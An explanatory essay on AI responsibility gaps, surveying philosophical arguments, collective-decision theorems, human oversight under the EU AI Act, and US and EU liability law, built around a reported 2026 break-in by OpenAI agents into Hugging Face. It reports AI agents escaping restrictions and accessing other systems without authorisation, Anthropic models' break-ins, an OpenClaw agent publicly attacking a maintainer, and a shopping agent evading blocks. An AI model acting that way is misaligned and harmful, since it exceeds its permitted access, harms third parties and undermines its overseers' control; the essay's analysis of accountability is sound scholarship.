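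Kraaijeveld replied that the urge for retribution is an unreliable guide to what is right. That may be true, but Danaher's worry is about what people will do, and an unjustified urge can still damage their trust in the courts. Königs answers the worry more directly, arguing that sanctions can be justified by their future effects, such as preventing further harm. They may also satisfy the public's desire for justice even if nobody deserves to suffer, though that depends on how people react.

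Königs also raises a broader challenge in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asking those who worry about gaps to explain when they occur and why they would matter. Danaher himself now thinks some gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that autonomous machines can relieve people of responsibility for certain tragic choices, in which every option has a serious moral cost. But somebody still has to decide how the machine will choose, so the relief may be partly an illusion.

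Gogoshin accepts that AI creates situations in which nobody is responsible, but denies that they are new or especially worrying. Gogoshin thinks the practice of blaming people is flawed and often harmful, and that its real benefits, such as encouraging responsible behaviour, don't require anyone to deserve blame.

This is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks a gap is bad in itself. It has less force against Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's practical concern that people who design and run AI systems have less reason to make them safe if they can regularly avoid blame. Gogoshin might reply that other incentives could also encourage safety, but somebody would have to put them in place.

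### Could the AI system itself be responsible?

Sparrow thinks an AI system can't close the gap by taking the blame itself, because a responsible agent must be a fitting target of punishment, and punishment has to make its target suffer. People could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but he finds it hard to imagine it suffering in a way that called for sympathy. If it did, it would count as a moral person, and armies would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in place of human soldiers.

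The requirement that whoever is blamed be able to suffer may be too strict. Companies can't suffer either, and people blame them all the time. Sparrow could say that blaming a company means blaming the people in it, but that is a further, disputed claim.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks people can hold AI systems to account much as they do one another, by imposing sanctions and correcting bad behaviour. Thomas Hellström had made a related suggestion about systems that learn from rewards and penalties. Goetze answers that retraining a model is more like retraining a dangerous dog. It may prevent the next attack, but it treats the dog as a problem to manage, not as someone who ought to have known better. Goetze seems right on this point, because correcting a system's behaviour is worth doing but doesn't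 establish that the system deserved blame.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, goes further and claims to prove that today's language models can't respond to norms at all. Sarma holds that an agent must treat some limits as absolute, so that no benefit can outweigh them, and must stop when it is about to cross one, even if carrying on has the highest expected value. Developers commonly train language models by having people rank the models' answers, turning the rankings into a single score, and adjusting the model to raise that score. Sarma argues that a single score makes every value tradeable against every other, so a model trained this way can only imitate a commitment to norms.

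Sarma's proof moves too quickly from how developers train a model to what the trained model does. Natural selection also favours organisms by a single measure, reproductive success, and it produced people who respond to norms. Sarma would reply that humans merely use optimisation, whereas it determines everything a language model does. But a language model doesn't normally calculate its training score when it answers a question, and training could in principle have produced an internal rule that makes it stop. It remains an open question whether any current model has such a rule, and whether the rule would amount to respecting a norm. Even if the proof fails, that doesn't show that any current model is blameworthy.

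In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) want to avoid such questions altogether. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, from which a society can give an AI system only those that solve a practical problem. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies and then harms someone. Under maritime law, if a ship does damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

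This proposal is compatible with Sarma's claim. A court can seize a ship without supposing that the ship understands maritime law, and it could seize an agent's money on the same basis. But because the proposal doesn't require the agent to understand anything, it gives victims someone to sue but not someone to blame. In the example, the obvious person to blame is the dead owner, who built or ran an agent that could keep operating after all human supervision ended.

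The arrangement would be riskier for AI systems that have owners, as the leading commercial models do. A company could name a harmful agent with little money as the responsible party and keep the profits itself. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose the idea mainly for agents whose owner is missing or unidentifiable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn more generally that legal personhood for machines may draw attention away from the people who should be preventing the harm.

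### Harm after reasonable care

Some blameless harm would remain even if every company behaved well. Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI systems to bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its use reduced the overall risk and kept the risk to each person as low as technically feasible.

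The culpability gap still exists, but it is much narrower than Matthias supposed. Nobody is to blame for the harm only if there was a good reason to use the system despite its risks and the people in charge took proper care to discover and limit those risks. It isn't enough that the system learned the harmful behaviour by itself.

The standard of proper care is much less settled for AI than for bridges, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller assume one. They also worry about letting engineers set the standard, since engineers may sincerely believe that nobody is to blame because they did everything their profession expects. Courts once relied on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor had been negligent, but they have tended to move away from this, partly because professional opinion can reflect the profession's interests. There is a similar reason for caution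 when an AI company reports that nobody could have foreseen what its model did.

The gaps in explanation are wider, because they can exist even when nothing goes wrong. Better tools for interpreting models would help, but specialists might need months to work out why a model gave a certain diagnosis, and the patient has to decide about treatment now. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a doctor must remain able to understand the system she uses and explain her decisions, and that officials must be able to do the same for citizens. Hospitals and governments can largely achieve this through the training they give staff and the systems they buy. If they don't, the people who made those choices should answer for the missing explanation.

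## Who is to blame when many people took part?

When a hospital buys an AI system that its doctors can't explain, one person seldom makes the decision alone. Managers pick the supplier, clinicians run a trial, lawyers approve the contract and a board agrees to the cost. If the system later harms a patient, each of them can truthfully say that they made only part of the decision.

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether they had acted knowingly and freely.

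### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing has the same problem and three more. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, list all four barriers:

- *Many hands*: the problem Thompson described in government.
- *Bugs*: people put harm down to unintended technical errors, as if nobody could have avoided them.
- *Scapegoating*: people blame a convenient target, such as the computer.
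- *Ownership without liability*: companies take the benefits of a system but disclaim responsibility for its harms.

A recent case combines several of these. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular software library, and published a personal attack on the maintainer who rejected it. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, and its licence disclaims all liability. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

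Nguyen and colleagues call such situations *constitutive*, meaning that no amount of effort can achieve accountability unless the arrangement changes. But somebody had set up that agent and left it running, so there was someone to blame. People didn't know who it was, and they might have found out if operators had been required to register their agents.

### Three people vote on a release

Even when we know who took part, it can be unclear who is responsible. Suppose three executives decide by majority vote whether to release a model. They vote at the same time, all three vote yes, and the model does serious harm. Each can say that the release would still have passed two to one if she had voted no. If people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, none of the three is responsible.

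Now suppose each executive has a veto. Any one of them could have stopped the release, so all three are responsible, and each can blame the other two for not stopping it.

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study the first problem. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it *whatever the others did*. If nobody meets this test, there is a responsibility gap, and if two or more people meet it, responsibility is diffused. This kind of gap comes from the voting rule and would exist without any AI, unlike Matthias's, which came from the unpredictability of learning machines.

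The test is demanding. If the executives vote two to one for release, either of the two who voted for it could have changed the result by switching sides. But neither could have guaranteed a different result in advance, so there is still a gap.

Voting openly and in turn doesn't solve the problem. If the first two executives vote yes, the release is settled and neither could have prevented it alone, so there is a responsibility gap. If the first votes yes and the other two vote no, the second and third are both responsible for holding the model back, because either could have secured the release.

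A veto can also leave nobody responsible when the harm comes from not acting. Naumov and Tao give the example of US Minuteman missiles, which need an order from the president and two officers turning keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, because each could have prevented it. But none of them alone can guarantee a launch, so nobody is responsible if the country fails to retaliate. By the same reasoning, an executive who is the only one to veto a useful medical model is not responsible for its absence.

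That is hard to believe, and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) mentions another sense of responsibility that avoids that conclusion. In many US states, a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner on death row. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed that he would live. But each refusal was enough to ensure his death, so both are responsible in this other sense.

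### Why the mathematics points to a dictator

Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what the others have already done, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*. In such a procedure, however the decision unfolds, one person can at some point secure either outcome. In their example, a dean may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three. The dean is always responsible, because she could have decided either way, and no committee member ever is. On this view, an executive who hands a difficult release decision to a committee remains responsible for it.

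*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves a similar result for diffusion. If people act one after another and can see earlier moves, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion, and with two people, one must be a dictator from the start. A majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but it leaves gaps, as the three executives show. An elected dictatorship need not be as bad as it sounds. A board is running one if it decides, release by release, whether the safety chief or the chief executive has the final say. Jiang and Naumov caution that such results hold only for the kinds of procedure they cover, and that many non-trivial procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion.

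An older theorem, from *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018), uses a less strict test. Under this test, a person is responsible if her action contributed to the outcome and she could have chosen one less likely to contribute. An action contributes if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome.

They are concerned with *fragmentation*, in which people are responsible for different features of the same result. In their example, a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie until the chair votes for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of a theorist but not of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

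Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with neither gaps nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship. The theorem needs at least three possible outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a yes-or-no vote on a release, but it would if the executives could also choose a limited release. Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship and want to avoid gaps, so they accept some fragmentation. This seems a minor drawback, because people who did different things often deserve blame for different things.

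Their test also removes the gap from the original example. Any two yes votes were enough for the release, so each executive's vote was a necessary part of a sufficient pair. Each could also have voted no, so all three are responsible under the test.

Thompson (2017) gives the better answer in *Designing Responsibility*. He considers the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it works for one member of a group, it works for every member, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts a person's action as a cause of the outcome if it would have been necessary had nobody else's action been enough to produce that outcome.

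The theorems are still useful for designing a procedure because they show who has the power to prevent an outcome, though not who deserves blame for it. Three executives who each had a veto and reason to think the model dangerous can all be blameworthy. In practice, the danger of diffused responsibility arises before the vote, when each executive may leave it to the others to object.

When nobody is responsible for a bad result, someone may still be to blame for that gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. A reviewer who was assigned the paper is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, no reviewer is responsible, and the chair is to blame for that, which they call second-order responsibility. They prove that if a fixed number of people each act once, in a known order, and the result is bad, someone is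 always responsible at some level.

### The Accountability Horizon

AI agents make the group larger and harder to predict. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proves that, in its mathematical model, sufficiently autonomous agents make it impossible to divide responsibility properly. The model concerns loops in which people and AI agents react to one another. In one example, an AI system makes a diagnosis, a second recommends a treatment, and a physician reviews the recommendation and sends new findings back to the first system.

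They require any division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

- *Attributability*: a participant can have a share only if its own action changed the probability of the outcome.
- *Foreseeability bound*: a participant's share can't be larger than the probability it could have given the outcome when it acted.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one participant's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 100%.

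An AI agent's autonomy score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If the lowest score in the loop is 0.7, then on the model's assumptions there are outcomes to which nobody in the loop could have given a probability above 0.3. Three participants can then have at most 0.9 of the responsibility between them, but completeness requires their shares to total 1. In general, responsibility cannot be fully divided when the lowest score exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants in the smallest loop. For three participants, the threshold is about 0.67.

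No real organisation is known to have crossed this threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example scores 0.175 and their financial trading example scores 0.621, but both use invented numbers. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random systems. The simulations confirmed that the mathematics was consistent, but not that it describes any actual company.

Some of the axioms fit real organisations better than others. Non-vacuity is reasonable, because a company has no real accountability if everyone's share of responsibility is trivial. But the contradiction comes from the other three axioms.

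The Completeness axiom requires shares of blame to add up to 100%, so a larger share for one person leaves less for the rest. But two people who plan a murder together are each fully to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of the axiom, but that doctrine lets a court hold each defendant liable for the *whole* harm, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

More strangely, the foreseeability bound implies that an executive who knowingly takes a 1% risk of a catastrophe could bear at most 1% of the responsibility for it. But as with the drunk driver, blame depends on whether the risk was unreasonable, and even a small risk of a catastrophe can be unreasonable.

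The three executives do not meet the attributability axiom. If each executive's two colleagues were certain to vote yes, no single vote changed the probability of release, so none of the three can have a share of the blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga trace this axiom to the same causal test that Braham and van Hees use, but that test would count all three as causes.

The model also assigns some responsibility to software. In the hospital loop, the physician's share can't exceed 82.5%, so the rest must go to the AI systems. If current AI systems can't be blamed, even this supposedly manageable example fails to satisfy the axioms.

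Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the *group* to have caused the outcome. An organisation that can't divide the blame among individuals might therefore bear it as a whole.

### Can a company be to blame as well as its members?

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a group can be responsible for something even when none of its members is. He calls this the "problem of no hands", according to *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009).

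His argument depends on how groups combine their members' opinions. Suppose three reviewers must judge whether a model is safe from misuse in cyberattacks, safe from misuse in biology and reliably under human control. Each finds a fault on a different question, so each opposes the release. The company counts the votes on each question separately, and each time two of the three reviewers found no fault. The company therefore releases the model even though every reviewer opposed it.

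Braham and van Hees answer that a reviewer who feared this result could have voted strategically, against the model on all three questions. They think there is a gap only if voting that way would be wrong. In a safety review it probably would be, because the company needs an honest answer to each question. But then the fault lies in the counting rule, and whoever chose it could have also asked the reviewers for an overall verdict.

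In this example the company believed the model was safe, though no one in it did. So it makes sense to say that the company misjudged the risk, and to blame it if it could have found a better way to decide. OpenAI as a company can be blamed in a similar way for failing to connect the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

A common objection is that blaming a group is unjust to members who did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes this as one of the main controversies about the idea. The objection is stronger against punishment than against blame, since innocent employees may lose their jobs if their company is fined, whereas saying that the company acted badly doesn't imply that its receptionist did.

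Thompson thinks it matters little in practice whether an organisation is a moral agent, since society can fine or condemn it either way. He objects to blaming only the organisation, because its members are then either all equally blameworthy or all excused. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have destroyed the commission. Thompson thinks the choice had serious drawbacks, including that future decision makers learned less about what individuals should have done differently.

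He admits that blaming individuals has limits too. Even after everyone has received their due share of blame, the harm may seem far greater than anything they did. He proposes appointing overseers with a duty to find and correct faults in the organisation's structure, so that people know whom to blame if the faults remain. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which can conflict because people often learn most about an organisation from friends who work there.

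### The last person in the chain

When many people share responsibility for a system, blame often falls on whoever handled it last. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers. The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona was in much the same position.

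A company could exploit the formal test of responsibility in the same way. If an employee must approve or reject every output, she can secure either outcome, so formally there is no responsibility gap. But Naumov and Tao recognise that responsibility requires knowledge as well as power. In their example, Alice hides a long and a short straw in her hand, and Bob draws the short one. He could have drawn the long one, but he didn't know which it was, so he isn't responsible for drawing the short one. By the same reasoning, an employee who can't tell good outputs from bad ones isn't responsible for approving a bad one.

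Even an expert may miss a bad output because of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine. In an experiment published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. The experiment was small and the researchers had planted the errors, but it suggests that having a qualified person sign off on an AI's output can be much weaker protection than it seems.

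The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses both what human overseers know and their power to intervene. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

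The Act places these duties on companies, so if an overseer lacks the power to intervene, that is evidence first of her employer's failure, and only then of her own. However, knowing about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it, and a person who has seconds to check each case can't use much of her training. Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that the EU's Digital Omnibus proposal has delayed meaningful enforcement of the Act to 2027–2028.

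Nguyen and colleagues use the term *nominal responsibility* for cases in which someone is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. They reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, including engineers, lawyers and researchers. Three passages concerned nominal responsibility, compared with 23 about responsibility spread across an organisation and 20 about people who didn't know or use the relevant standards. The original interviews weren't designed to ask about nominal responsibility, so the count doesn't show how common it is.

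A hospital can easily check whether its doctors are really overseeing an AI system. It can find out how often they have overruled the system, how long they had for each case and what happened to those who disagreed with it. If no doctor has ever overruled the system, either it has made no serious mistakes or the doctors aren't really overseeing it, and the hospital should find out which before a patient is harmed.

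## Who is liable in law when an AI system does harm?

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. A patient injured by a hospital's AI system can sue without first deciding who deserves moral blame. She may have several legal claims, each requiring her to prove different things.

### What a claimant or prosecutor must show

*Negligence* is the most general claim. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her harm. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A developer that skips a $1 million safeguard against a 1% chance of $500 million in damage fails this test, because the expected loss is $5 million.

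Courts also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm and owed the victim a duty of care. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

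Under *strict liability*, it doesn't matter how careful the defendant was. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. The victim still has to prove that the tiger injured her.

In *product liability*, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but she need not show that the manufacturer was careless. In design cases, though, American courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took care. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They argue that the chatbot's design made it unsafe for ordinary consumers and minors, according to the *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers.

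American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. But the bill, as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), would make developers liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care", which is in effect the test for negligence.

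A prosecutor has to prove more than someone suing for negligence does, and beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. The defendant must have intended the result, known that it would follow, or been reckless, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. A person who should have noticed a risk but didn't can lose a negligence suit, but is seldom guilty of a crime.

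### The suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in. According to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), this appears to be the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm its rogue systems caused. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit.

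LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The Act forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing such access. Only the computer's owner or lessee can sue under the Act, so LASST relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices.

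A claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST argues that it did, because it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in principle in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against an insurer, but it held that the cost of the lawsuit itself doesn't count as a loss. Private claimants can't recover damages under this law, and LASST isn't asking for any.

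Proving who knew what will be harder. The complaint described in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". To accept the allegation about the agents, a court would have to accept that software can have knowledge in the legal sense.

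The allegation about employees depends on ordinary evidence, and OpenAI has published some of it, including the warnings its staff had in May and June. But employees who knew that agents had escaped their restrictions did not necessarily know that the agents would enter another company's servers. Wilful blindness usually means deliberately avoiding the truth, whereas OpenAI's employees seem to have failed to connect the warnings.

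LASST also argues that OpenAI unfairly leaves others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. This may be its better argument, because a business practice can be unfair without being a crime.

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which the legislature passed in 2025 as AB 316, bars one defense that OpenAI might have raised. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Matthias argued that a machine's independence could excuse its manufacturer, but manufacturers can no longer use that excuse in a California civil court.

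The section leaves other defences in place, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that its agents, not the company, carried out the break-in, but it can still argue that nobody there could have foreseen it. The section also doesn't remove the need to prove the knowledge that the computer-crime law requires.

In a press statement, OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit", but did not answer the claims individually. At the end of September the case was at its earliest stage, and the court had not ruled on any of the claims. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over the break-in, so a court may decide some of the same questions even if it finds that LASST had no right to sue.

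Winning the case might achieve less than LASST hopes. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, wants an order that pushes the whole industry to change how it develops AI. But part of the order would forbid OpenAI to "knowingly" access computers, or cause them to be accessed, without authorisation, which California law already forbids. A court could punish a breach as contempt, though somebody would again have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The case also raises the question of when a court may halt AI development, a remedy other claimants have sought more directly.

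### Why federal hacking law fits badly

Critics have long said that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers too much. *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), from the digital rights group EFF, objects that the Act punishes access "without authorization" but never defines the term. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) argues that the Act covers too little when AI agents carry out the break-in. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

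Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. But prosecuting the company may be harder when the intruder is software, because a company is usually guilty of a crime because one of its employees is, and there may be no guilty employee.

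Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a way around this. One provision of the Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and set it to exploit software with some connection to the internet. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the provision still requires the access to be intentional.

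Their precedents have the same weakness, because both involved software deliberately sent into other people's systems. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and did more damage than he intended. In a 2021 case, a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that damaged customers' cars. OpenAI, by contrast, set its agents to attack test targets that did not include Hugging Face.

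The law works better when people know what their agent is doing. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because its shopping agent kept using Amazon's site after Amazon told the company to stop and tried to block the agent. A federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both federal and California law, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*. An appeals court has since suspended her order while it considers the case.

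Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks that AI companies are now in a similar position. The first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know they could do this, but after several such incidents, no company can say that now. This is a strong argument that the next company whose agents break out will be negligent, and perhaps reckless. It is weaker as proof of knowledge, since a carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people without knowing about any particular crash in advance. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the Act as it stands.

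In June, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the Act against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to respond by recording every decision to reduce safeguards, including who approved it and why. Such a record would help a careful company, but it could also prove that a careless one knew the risk.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Krook describes how an AI agent could pursue a user's lawful goal by hiring people through an online job platform to do small tasks that together amount to a crime. The workers may not know what they are part of, the user never asked for a crime, and the agent can't have a guilty mind in law. Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, and a separate offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards.

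### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced the bill, but a day later *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described it as still planned.

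Accounts of its liability standard differ too. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, by the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), describes a stricter test for developers, who would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, *or should have known*, that their agent was capable of hacking.

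If OpenAI was negligent but not reckless, as its disclosures suggest, a prosecutor might fail under a recklessness standard but succeed under a "should have known" standard. The second standard would also make carelessness a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Criminal law sometimes punishes carelessness, as when a grossly negligent doctor kills a patient, but usually only when the lapse is extreme and someone has died.

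Ohm asked Congress to let people sue developers and deployers when an AI agent's cyberattack harms them. The Act already allows civil suits, but only over a violation, so the claimant must still prove intent. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

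Most Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. On the day LASST sued, the heads of several AI companies signed a statement of safety commitments at the White House. Trump called the statement "morally binding", but such a promise gives an injured person no grounds to sue.

British law may have a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

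### Suits by states and the Federal Trade Commission

Public authorities in the United States have mostly relied on consumer protection law, which often doesn't require them to prove intent to harm. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The state's attorney general accuses them of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

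Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. These suits are partly about what the company told the public, so the states can rely on its advertising and internal warnings without having to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

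The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Ohm thinks the same ban could cover hacking by AI agents. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation and can only order it to change its conduct, so an investigation may end without any penalty for what the company did.

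### The European Union's product rules

The European Union has gone further in treating AI as a product. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

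The directive eases the claimant's burden of proof, which matters when a company holds the evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, can presume a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut either presumption.

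When courts judge whether a product is safe, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. If Matthias's self-teaching lift injured someone, it might therefore be defective because of the way it learns. But manufacturers keep a defence that resembles his argument. They escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The test is what anyone could have known, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states may abolish the defence.

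The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under it, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. OpenAI was also testing research models that it had not put on the market.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of what this one omits. It would have applied to claims based on fault, such as a suit by a job applicant whom a program had unlawfully rejected. If she proved that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the program's decision. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The separate laws of the 27 member states still govern such claims.

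### Arguments about strict liability

Ohm also recommended strict liability for AI developers and deployers when a cyberattack by an AI system causes serious physical injury or death. One reason for such a rule is that victims of AI accidents rarely have the evidence to prove carelessness. For example, most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in comes from OpenAI.

The economist Steven Shavell gave another reason in 1980. Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability it does, so it has to consider whether the activity is worth doing at all. Negligence law gives an AI company a reason to improve containment of a hacking test, while strict liability also gives it a reason to run fewer tests or use weaker models.

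Opponents answer that this would discourage useful work. Most of the benefit of a medical model goes to patients, so a developer that has to pay for all the harm may hold back a model that would save lives. Reason argued that Hawley's liability bills would set back American AI and the economy. The objection is strong for a diagnostic tool in a region without doctors, but weaker for a hacking test that a company could run in better isolation.

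Strict liability could also discourage companies from looking for harm. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only by searching its records. A company that had to pay for every incident it found might search less thoroughly, unless the law also punished it for failing to report.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard want the liability rule to depend on the kind of AI system, and they use medieval English law on dogs as their model. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how they sort systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. They compare a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian, and a system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. They compare a freely copied, low-risk model to a fox, and a dangerous system beyond anyone's control to a wolf, which medieval communities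 tried to exterminate.

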